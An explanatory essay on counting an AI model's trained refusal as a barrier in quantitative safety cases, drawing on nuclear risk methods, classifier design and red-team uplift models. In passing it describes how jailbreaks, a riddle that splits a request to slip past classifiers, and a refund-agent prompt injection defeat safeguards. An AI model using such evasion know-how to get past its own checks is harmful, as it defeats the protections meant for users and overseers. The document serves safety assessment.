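# Counting a Model's Refusal as a Barrier in a Quantitative Safety Argument

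## What it means to count a refusal as a barrier

AI developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. This trained response is called a refusal. Refusals sometimes fail, and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many developers therefore add classifiers, separate AI models that scan requests and answers and block those that look dangerous, but these sometimes fail too. Tests can measure both failure rates. A developer who wants to show that a system is safe enough to release must then either count the refusal as a barrier that stops a known share of attacks or leave it out of the argument and rely on other protections.

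### Safety cases and barriers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and other industries, including cars and healthcare, have since done the same. AI companies are adopting it too. Google DeepMind's researchers write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that they aim to build safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low.

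*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the system is initially assumed to be unsafe.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a model that can act through software as well as write text, to answer customers and to look up and send their records. The top claim of its safety case might be that hostile requests will cause a leak less than once in fifty years, or 0.02 times a year. Narrower claims would support this one, such as that the agent refuses 95% of attempts to extract other people's records. The evidence for that narrower claim might be a test in which 5 of 100 attacks got past the refusal. The objective would be far stricter for catastrophic harm. Buhl and colleagues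 sketch a sample objective under which a system is unacceptable if its yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more.

A claim with a number in it calls for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often accidents happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the method to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century, where engineers split a complex failure into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined the results. One common tool is the event tree. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, the analyst begins with a single starting event and draws a branch at each safety function, one path for success and one for failure. The frequency of the worst path is a product:

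accidents a year = starting events a year × chance that barrier 1 fails × chance that barrier 2 fails × …

Each of these chances is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a barrier fails when something calls on it.

A barrier is anything that can stop a sequence of events before it ends in harm. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator of offshore safety, includes operational and organisational elements as well as technical ones. A trained refusal easily fits such a broad definition, so the dispute is over credit, meaning the risk reduction attributed to a barrier in a safety argument. Unlike established industries, AI has no settled rules on how much credit to give a barrier.

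### How the safeguards work

After its first stage of training, a language model has broad abilities but no built-in habit of refusing. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report series from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how developers add this habit. They fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour, including declining to give bomb-making instructions. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, turn those preferences into a reward signal, and train the model to increase that reward. In newer variants, another AI system supplies the feedback by applying a written set of principles.

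A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous ability. The Forum's report describes safety training as a change to surface behaviour, which is why jailbreaks work. A model that refuses a direct request may comply when an attacker rephrases it, breaks it into steps or hides it in another context. Anyone able to retrain the model can undo the safety training, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples.

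Classifiers are separate from the main model. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains how the company builds a classifier. Staff write rules that separate allowed content from restricted content, generate training data from those rules, and train a smaller model on the data until it learns to tell the two apart.

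Attackers have found gaps between classifiers that check the request and those that check the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the example of a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer reads like a fairy tale on its own, but the clues in the question point to hydrochloric acid. Anthropic's researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request while the model is still writing.

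A classifier's error rate depends partly on where the developer sets the boundary. A more cautious setting catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests (false refusals). Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, then redrew the boundary in August 2026, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest system flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version.

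Account bans apply to a person across many requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a scheme in which repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and identity checks make it hard to come back under a new name. SC Media reports that OpenAI combines automated and human review and weighs severity and repeat behaviour. Software enforces a ban the same way every time, but the decision to ban usually begins with a classifier's flag and carries over that classifier's errors.

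A permission check is a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary software or hardware enforces it with the same result every time, whatever the model outputs. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, describe a "policy engine" that intercepts each action an agent proposes. One of their rules blocks any purchase over $500 and requires the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. The limit still applies when an attacker has fully deceived the model. Writing the same rule into the model's instructions gives much weaker protection. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, describe a customer with a $149 order who tells a refund agent to ignore its instructions and pay out $10,000. They call an instruction never to refund more than the order total a "soft constraint" because the attacker's text can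 override it.

### Measured rates and written rules

Trained refusal and classifiers are both model-level safeguards that are learned from examples and have a non-zero error rate. An engineer can read the $500 rule, test it at $499 and $501, and compare the code with a specification. Nobody can do this with a refusal, because training produces a tendency spread across billions of numbers inside the model. To find out how strong that tendency is, an engineer has to attack the model many times and count how often it refuses.

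A measured refusal rate depends on both the model and the attacks used to test it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to beat the company's earlier models, and OpenAI warns that those earlier models' low scores do not represent ordinary traffic. In a harsher test in the same document, attackers adjust their approach as they go, and the model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. One model therefore has many failure rates, and a safety case needs a justification for the one it uses.

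Some published rates do not fit the formula because they measure how often attackers discover a jailbreak. Once an attacker has found one that works, the chance that it works on the next request may be close to one. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, count how often paid attackers discovered a serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but the older system's rate would have produced only about four discoveries in 226,000 queries, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

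Feakins and colleagues object to resting a safety case on such tests alone. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it survived testing.

Deterministic controls also fail, but because the rule is wrong or incomplete. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document can be what the user wants or can be data theft, and a simple rule cannot distinguish the two cases. Saboo and Dong's demonstration code, for example, blocks a change to the orders table unless the text of the command contains the figure 149.00. A command that set the refund to 10000.00 and mentioned 149.00 somewhere else would pass every time.

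### The simplest calculation

The invented company's agent receives 1,000 hostile requests a year. Its trained refusal failed on 5 of 100 test attacks, its output classifier fails on 2% of attacks, and there is a 1% chance that its permission check has a flaw that would let an attack through.

| Stage | Chance of failure | Attacks a year that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests arrive | – | 1,000 |
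| Trained refusal | 0.05 | 50 |
| Output classifier | 0.02 | 1 |
| Permission check | 0.01 | 0.01 |

So 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.01 breaches a year, which meets the objective of fewer than 0.02. If the refusal gets no credit, the rate is 0.2 a year, or one breach every five years, and the system misses the objective. With credit for the permission check alone, the rate is 10 a year. Whether the company may release this agent therefore depends on how much credit the refusal gets.

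The answer of 0.01 breaches a year is an average of two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and doesn't mean one breach a century. The refusal and classifier figures are shares of attacks, but the last figure is the chance that the software check has a flaw. There is a 99% chance that the check is sound and stops the one attack a year that reaches it, so the company has no breaches. There is a 1% chance that it is flawed, in which case the company has about one breach a year until somebody finds the flaw.

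The multiplication also holds only under three assumptions. One is that the rates from testing hold under real attack. Even if real attackers behave like the testers, 5 failures in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11% (a 95% confidence interval). At 11%, the result is 0.022 breaches a year, just over the limit. Real attackers may also be better than the testers, or try more often.

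The layers must also fail independently. The classifier's 0.02 failure rate has to hold for the 50 attacks that got past the refusal, and those may well be the most sophisticated of the thousand.

Finally, every layer has to be active for every request. This condition can fail, for example when developers give vetted researchers versions of a model with reduced refusal training, as the Frontier Model Forum's report describes. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the system is in use.

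### Four positions

People who make safety arguments disagree about how to count a refusal. Some assign it a failure probability and multiply that by the failure probabilities of the other barriers, so that learned safeguards get the kind of analysis that *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) brings over from older industries. Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, instead base the credit on estimates of how much time an attacker must spend to get around the safeguards and how many attackers would give up first. Others give credit mainly to deterministic controls, as Saboo and Dong do when they design on the assumption that someone can trick the model. Still others judge the safeguards as a whole without a number, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

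## The case for a failure probability

Leaving a barrier out of a calculation has the same effect as giving it a failure probability of 1. The invented company's refusal stopped 95 of 100 test attacks, so 0.05 is almost certainly closer to the truth than 1. People who want to treat a refusal like any other fallible barrier begin with this argument. They agree that refusals fail, but engineers have been counting barriers that fail for half a century and have developed rules for how far to trust each kind.

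### Fallible barriers in older industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, this was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure with event trees and fault trees. Unlike an event tree, a fault tree works backward from the accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Both can include human error as well as equipment failure. For example, analysts assign a failure probability both to a valve and to the operator who has to notice an alarm and close it.

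The operator is the closer comparison for a trained refusal. Nobody can inspect an operator's reasoning line by line. Training gives the operator a tendency to do the right thing, and engineers judge that tendency by how often people in that position have done so. In its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for automatic equipment where protection must be fast and reliable, but it may accept operators following a procedure where the requirement is less demanding or there is more time.

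Giving the refusal no credit is cautious for a yes-or-no decision about release, but misleading when the company uses the same calculation for other decisions. Suppose the company can make only one improvement, either halving the refusal's failures or halving the chance of a flaw in the permission check. With all three layers in the formula, either improvement cuts the result from 0.01 breaches a year to 0.005. With the refusal left out, halving its failures appears to achieve nothing. The company would also overestimate the emergency it needs to plan for. If the permission check turns out to have a flaw, the full formula predicts about one breach a year, while a formula with only the permission check predicts 1,000.

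ONR deals with this by using two kinds of figure. In its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), best estimates are normal inside a plant's PRA, while other failure probabilities are conservative and hold with 95% to 99% confidence. Researchers working for ONR have also recommended guidance on breaking down digital control systems in a PRA, partly to make the results less conservative.

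Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of AI companies in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Companies typically test a model for dangerous capabilities and apply a set of safeguards if it scores high enough. Because they never measure the risk itself, they cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether the safeguards are sufficient.

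### Layers of protection analysis

In the 1990s the chemical industry developed a shorter method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). It takes less work than a full event tree because the analyst follows one cause to one consequence at a time. For the invented company the steps would go like this:

1. The analyst picks a cause and a consequence, here a hostile request and a leak of another customer's records.
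2. The company sets a target, here 0.02 leaks a year.
3. The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs, which is 1,000 times a year, and assumes for the moment that nothing stops it.
4. Dividing the frequency by the target gives the risk reduction that the company needs: 1,000 ÷ 0.02 = 50,000.
5. The analyst lists the independent protection layers and gives each one a probability of failure on demand. One divided by that probability is the layer's risk reduction factor, which is 20 for the refusal, 50 for the classifier and 100 for the permission check.
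6. Multiplying the factors gives 100,000, twice what the company needs. If the product had fallen short, the company would have had to add a layer or strengthen one.

Most of the judgement goes into step 5, because a safeguard has to meet three conditions before it counts as an independent protection layer.

A barrier has to be effective, which means it can by itself stop this cause from leading to this consequence. The refusal qualifies as long as the model is the only route to the records, since an agent that declines to look up a record leaks nothing. It gets no credit against a thief who has stolen the database password, because the thief can reach the records without the model.

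The refusal has to be independent of the cause and of every other layer in the list. If the analyst chooses "the agent tries to send another customer's record" as the cause, the refusal has already failed, and listing it as a layer would count it twice. The research group SaferAI follows a similar rule in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, leaving out any step whose failure would repeat an earlier one. It is harder to show that the refusal is independent of the classifier, since the same attack may defeat both.

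Finally, a barrier must be auditable through tests and records. Refusals meet this condition well because a company can run thousands of attacks against a model and log every result, which a nuclear plant cannot easily do with an emergency cooling system.

Analysts also limit the credit they give weaker layers. In process plants, they usually assign a failure probability no lower than 0.1 to an ordinary control system not built to a safety standard. They commonly assign about the same probability to an operator's response to an alarm.

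### Safety integrity levels

For automatic protection, many industries use the bands in IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. Each band is a safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
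| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The invented company's refusal, with a failure probability of 0.05, and its classifier, at 0.02, both fall in the lowest band, SIL 1, but neither safeguard would earn a SIL 1 rating. At least one AI company, xAI, already has a numeric threshold for refusals.

A test of 100 attacks may be too small to support a claim in the lowest band. If the company has to state a failure probability with 95% confidence, 5 failures in 100 attacks support a claim of 0.102, and at 99% confidence they support 0.126, both just outside that band. The company could fix this by testing more, because 50 failures in 1,000 attacks would support a claim of about 0.07 even at 99% confidence.

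The bands in the table also don't apply to the refusal, and more testing would not change that. They are for a safety function that has to act no more than once a year. When demands are more frequent, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 covers rates from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The model receives 1,000 attacks a year, and the refusal fails to stop 50 of them. That is about 0.006 failures an hour, more than 500 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows.

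A rating also depends on how engineers built the system. IEC 61508 has separate requirements for avoiding design faults, and they get stricter at each level. For software, developers have to consider techniques such as formal methods (mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification), defensive programming and modular design. These techniques make little sense for a refusal, which nobody writes as code. A level applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor that detects a danger to the device that acts on it, so even ordinary software cannot be "SIL 2" on its own.

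### Caps on credit for software

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide how much a good test record can earn for a computer system. The arithmetic is simple if the system passes every test. When a system fails on a share p of demands, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim p with 99% confidence, the tester needs that chance to be no more than 1%, which gives:

n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p)

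Claiming a failure probability of 0.05 requires 90 tests without a failure. Claiming 0.0001 requires about 46,000, and ONR gives the same figure. ONR treats 0.0001 as the lowest failure probability that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, so a million tests without a failure would support no stronger claim than 46,000 would. ONR leaves room for a lower figure if software engineering advances.

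A system that comes with little evidence gets far less credit. ONR generally doesn't let a plant's operator claim a failure probability below about 0.3 for any computer-based system unless the operator can justify the lower figure. The justification has two parts. "Production excellence" means that the developer followed accepted standards, managed quality and tested every function. "Independent confidence-building" means that a team with no ties to the supplier examined the finished software, preferably with different methods. A refusal could meet some of these requirements, since outsiders can attack the model and report how often they succeed, but they cannot read through a refusal as they would code.

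ONR also limits the credit given to combinations of systems, and this limit bears most directly on AI safeguards. ONR tells inspectors to be wary when a safety case reduces the frequency of an accident by combining several low-integrity computer systems, because small amounts of credit can combine into an inappropriately large one, and software faults that affect more than one system are difficult to find. All such systems in one accident sequence should therefore be given a combined failure probability no lower than about 0.1. If the safety case needs a lower figure, the inspector should consider treating each system as a full safety system, with the two-part justification that this requires.

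The 0.1 figure comes from the guide for inspectors, not the higher-ranking Safety Assessment Principles. The nearest thing in the principles is a limit on claims about common-cause failure, where several barriers fail together for one shared reason. For a simple system, ONR generally accepts no claim better than one such failure in 100,000 demands. For complex or novel systems, it suggests that 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 may be more suitable. The invented company claims 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 for its two learned layers together, which is already 1 in 1,000. The principles also require any reliability claim to take account of how novel the system is.

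ONR's counterparts abroad take a similar position. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software sets out the common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries. They do not allow a plant to claim high reliability from several low-reliability systems, such as four systems that each have a failure probability of 0.1 in place of one at 0.0001. They call for "extreme caution" about any claimed failure probability below 0.0001 for a single system. They say their positions still apply when a nuclear plant considers using artificial intelligence, including machine learning.

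No regulator has imposed such a cap on AI companies, but it is easy to see what one would do. If the refusal and the classifier count as one barrier worth 0.1, the calculation becomes:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 breach a year

| Credit for the two learned layers | Chance that an attack passes both | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit, multiplied | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Capped as one barrier | 0.1 | 1 |
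| No credit | 1 | 10 |

The capped result is 100 times the original and 50 times the company's target of 0.02. As before, it is an average over a 99% chance of no breaches and a 1% chance of about 100 a year. To meet the target under the cap, the company would have to show that the chance of a flaw in its permission check is at most 1 in 5,000, rather than 1 in 100.

The permission check is software too, so ONR's general limit of 0.3 would apply to it until the company justified a lower figure. At 0.3, there would be 30 breaches a year. The company is much more likely to justify a lower figure for the check than for the refusal, because an independent team can compare a short rule with its specification.

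The cap rules out the simple multiplication that gave 0.01. But it still credits software that nuclear inspectors do not much trust with a tenfold reduction in risk, so giving a refusal no credit would be stricter than the inspectors' rule. It is uncertain how well the figure applies to refusals, because a nuclear protection system mostly responds to plant faults, while people actively look for weak points in a model's refusals.

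### Risk models for AI

Researchers began adapting these methods to AI in earnest in 2025, and they have handled safeguards in different ways.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment explain why the older method needs changing. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts. They liken the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Their framework, called PRA for AI, therefore asks assessors to place each likelihood in a broad band, typically an order of magnitude wide, and to write down the assumptions behind it. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* summarises it, the framework's formula for likelihood is:

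chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm

A refusal has no term of its own here. An assessor could count it as lowering either the chance of misuse or the chance that misuse causes harm, but not both. The broad bands suit the evidence developers have. A refusal that fails on 5% of attacks lowers the estimate by a factor of 20, a little more than one band, and failure rates of 5% and 10% would often put the estimate in the same band. The researchers also warn that a false assumption about safeguards may invalidate a whole assessment. That is a reason to record the refusal rate as an assumption that somebody has to keep checking.

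SaferAI's models of AI misuse are more detailed. Murray and colleagues built nine of them for different kinds of cyberattack. Each multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They then estimated how AI changes each factor. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the total risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

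These estimates mostly leave out refusals. A sample question from the methodology is about what a crime group could do with "full access" to a model, which describes the risk before any safeguards apply. The analyst considers safeguards afterwards, when someone sets a limit on risk. The analyst then works out how much mitigation would keep the risk below that limit, measures how much the existing safeguards provide, and compares the two.

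The invented company needs a factor of 50,000. The permission check supplies a factor of 100, so the learned layers have to supply a factor of 500. They supply 1,000 if the company multiplies their measured rates, but only 10 under a cap like ONR's. Unlike a single formula, this method lets anyone who disagrees about the credit for refusals change that number without redoing the threat estimate.

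*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports the results of a workshop of 22 experts and finds no consensus on the best methods. It compares SaferAI's method with one that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. Safeguards are separate events in the diagram, so an analyst could make the refusal's failure probability depend on the attacker's skill instead of fixing it at 0.05 for every attacker.

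Such detail increases the number of parameter pairs that might be correlated. The invented company's four-number formula contains six pairs, a model with five parameters has ten, and a model with ten parameters has 45. Most current models assume that there are no correlations, and the workshop paper calls this assumption "rarely justified".

The experts also wanted a running record of the assumptions behind each parameter, including how well countermeasures work, with the evidence for each one. They thought updates should happen when new evidence appears, such as a novel attack campaign or a much more capable AI model, and not only on a fixed schedule. Some thought that current risk models may only give a lower bound on risk, because each covers a small part of what could go wrong. Such a risk model can help a company choose between safeguards, but it is a weak basis for saying a system is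 safe.

Nobody can check a risk model of catastrophic AI misuse against past catastrophes, because none have happened. But the developer can measure the refusal rate before release and look for failures in the logs afterwards, so it is one of the few numbers in the safety argument with direct evidence behind it. This is a strong reason to include it. It would be odd to accept a guess about the number of attackers but reject a measurement of how often the model refuses them.

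Older industries, however, combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five use deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events and probabilities for the wider range of risks. This precedent supports giving a refusal a failure probability when a hard control is also in place, but gives much less support to replacing the hard control with the refusal.

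### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Some numbers in a risk model, such as how many criminal groups will try a new kind of attack, have no data to support them. Analysts then ask experts for estimates, using a structured procedure that should reduce overconfidence. SaferAI uses one called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The group then discusses the results, each expert revises their estimate, and the organisers combine the revised figures.

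For every number, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. To link the answers to tests of AI models, SaferAI names a task from a benchmark and asks the experts to imagine a model that can reliably do this task but nothing harder. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a crime group with that model is to develop a certain type of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

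A computer then draws a value for each number from the range that an expert gave, runs the calculation, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. The ranges can move the answer even when nobody changes a best guess. For quantities such as the number of attacks, SaferAI uses a curve with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose experts agree that the invented company will most likely face 1,000 hostile requests a year, and the probability curve runs from 300 to 5,000. The average is 1,550, because the curve extends much further above 1,000 than below it. Using the average instead of 1,000 raises the expected number of breaches from 0.01 to 0.0155 a year.

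Murray and colleagues tried the procedure with nine cybersecurity experts on one of their scenarios. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. If this pattern holds for other systems, the least reliable number in the invented company's calculation may be the 1,000 attacks rather than the 0.05 probability.

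Because experts are scarce, the team also had language models play experts with different backgrounds. The models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their quantity estimates often assumed a much smaller effect from AI, so their total risk estimate was lower. They also expressed less uncertainty. The workshop paper raises the concern that this method uses AI models to judge the risks of similar AI models.

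SaferAI has some evidence, from a small test with one reviewer, that human review catches bad numbers. It sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three.

### Confidence in the whole argument

A safety case can give a probability without establishing how confident anyone should be that it is right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied this uncertainty in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They used a small piece of a safety case that argued a model lacked the ability to help with serious cyberattacks, so refusals played no part in it. The piece had seven components, all of which had to hold.

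To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. They calculated this in two ways. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Adding the doubts gives 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%, which leaves about 95%. With 95% confidence in each component, the product would have been only 70%.

The invented company's result also depends on seven things: the four numbers in the formula and the three assumptions that test rates hold under real attack, that the layers fail independently and that every layer is always active. Few people would claim 99.3% confidence in any of those assumptions. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case. They still found the exercise useful, because estimating confidence can improve the safety case.

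They suggest that it might help to support the same claim with several different arguments, so that the conclusion could stand even if one failed. A developer can also make a weaker claim with more confidence. In the company's test, the refusal failed against 5 of 100 attacks. For someone who began with no view about its true failure rate, this result gives about 39% confidence that the rate is below 0.05, and about 95% confidence that it is below 0.1. But at 0.1 the company just misses its objective, even with full credit for the other two layers, so it would need a larger test or a better refusal.

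## The case for counting the attacker's time and effort

A failure probability describes a single attack, but an attacker who is refused can try again. The invented company's refusal stops 95% of attacks. If every new attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting past the refusal within 14 attempts, and a 95% chance within 59. Such a refusal hardly seems to be a barrier to a patient attacker.

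But each failed attempt to get an answer takes time, and a dangerous project may need dozens or hundreds of answers. Many people who start one will give up before they have them all. A safeguard can therefore prevent most of the harm even if a determined attacker eventually gets every answer. Clymer and colleagues worked out this argument in detail in May 2025, for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Their novice has little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a project as an attempt to cause harm only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

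### How testers measure the effort

The developer first asks experts on the threat to write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to the harm. The team that builds the safeguards does not see these requests, so it cannot tune the safeguards to them. A red team, a group with an incentive to break the system, then tries to get the model to answer the requests. Its members may rephrase a request, split it into parts, take the requests in any order and use anything a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks from black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).

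Each tester's results form a curve of requests the model has answered against time spent getting around the safeguards. If a tester needs a new trick for every request, the curve rises slowly and steadily. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak, one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, the curve may stay flat for days and then rise sharply.

Clymer and colleagues want any error in the test to make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Testers can start with the easiest requests, for example, while a real novice needs particular answers in a particular order. The testers should also be more skilled than the average novice. Contractors get a bonus for success, the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest, and nobody on the team should own shares in the developer.

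The delay caused by account bans needs to be measured separately, because constant bans would leave the testers little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have lost one, and the developer adds a penalty to their time for each ban. A different red team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot try. If a tester would have lost 15 accounts and each replacement takes two days, bans add 30 days.

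The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the times that the testers actually spent.

### The uplift model

Uplift is the extra harm that people can cause because they have the AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure it against what conventional tools already make possible. Clymer and colleagues define it as:

uplift = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk with no assistant

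Both risks have the same form:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, and *t* is the time a person puts in. *f* describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p* is the chance of success for someone who puts in time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f*, and *p* for people with no assistant. They use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate *p* for people using an assistant without safeguards.

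The red team's measurements determine *p* for the safeguarded assistant:

p_safeguarded(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r ÷ Q)

In this equation, *r* is a number of requests, *Q* is how many a person would make per day if nothing stopped them, and *E(r)* is the time it takes to get around the safeguards for all *r* requests. The attacker makes the same progress as they would without safeguards, but later.

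Clymer and colleagues' printed formula for the risk with no assistant mistakenly uses the *p* for the unprotected assistant instead of the separate *p* they define for no assistant. As printed, it would subtract the unprotected risk from the safeguarded risk. The result would be zero or negative for any safeguard that only slows attackers down, so every model with such a safeguard would pass. The calculation below uses the no-assistant curve, as the definitions require.

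Suppose a project needs 100 answers and a person can use 5 a day, so the project takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant. Getting around the safeguards takes an extra half day per request, which brings the total to 70 days. Ten people start each year, and anyone who gets all 100 answers succeeds. Of the people who start, 40% would keep going for 20 days and 5% for 70 days. Without any assistant, the project takes 100 days, and 2% would keep going that long.

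| Scenario | Days needed | Share who last that long | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 2% | 0.2 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 40% | 4 | 3.8 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 70 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The safeguards cut the number of successes eightfold and the uplift almost thirteenfold, although the assistant eventually answers every request from anyone who persists. A test that measured only whether attackers can eventually get answers would show no benefit from these safeguards.

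The reduction depends on the two percentages, which come from expert judgement because nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers persist. If 15% rather than 5% would last 70 days, the reduction would be less than threefold. Those who last longest may also be the most capable. If their successes did twice the average damage, the eightfold cut in successes would reduce harm only fourfold.

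Evasion time also depends on luck, so Clymer and colleagues treat it as a range of possible values. Suppose one attacker in ten finds a universal jailbreak immediately and the others each need about 56 extra days. The average is still 50 days. But 40% of the lucky group succeed, and if 4.5% of the others keep going for the 76 days they need, about 8% of all attempts succeed, which makes the reduction fivefold.

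The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some of them are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

1. A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed.
2. A fixed number of attempts happens each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time that the harm takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected assistant.
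6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

Attackers who share jailbreaks violate the third assumption, because one person's work then saves time for everyone else. The fourth would fail if the assistant also helped people cause more damage per success or made them less likely to be caught. The fifth is doubtful because a person who cannot get an answer from the assistant may find it in a textbook, in which case the safeguards delay that person less than the red team measured.

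### When a jailbreak becomes public

The extra half day per request disappears once somebody publishes a working universal jailbreak. The project then takes 20 days again, 40% of people last that long, and successes rise from 0.5 to 4 a year.

Clymer and colleagues therefore make the credit depend on what the developer does after release. The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below a threshold, and the red team keeps attacking it for as long as it is in use. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will pass the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

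To find out whether a one-month response is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which novices start at random times and all the safeguards fail on a chosen day. Each attacker keeps their progress and continues from that day at the unprotected speed. In the example above, someone 35 days into the project has 50 answers and needs 10 more days instead of 35. With the settings the researchers chose, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough. They assumed that the jailbreak would not attract new attackers, though a well-publicised one might.

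Different settings could easily give a different answer. The developer's one-month deadline is too late for the 20-day project, because someone who starts on the day the jailbreak appears finishes ten days before it. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too long if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

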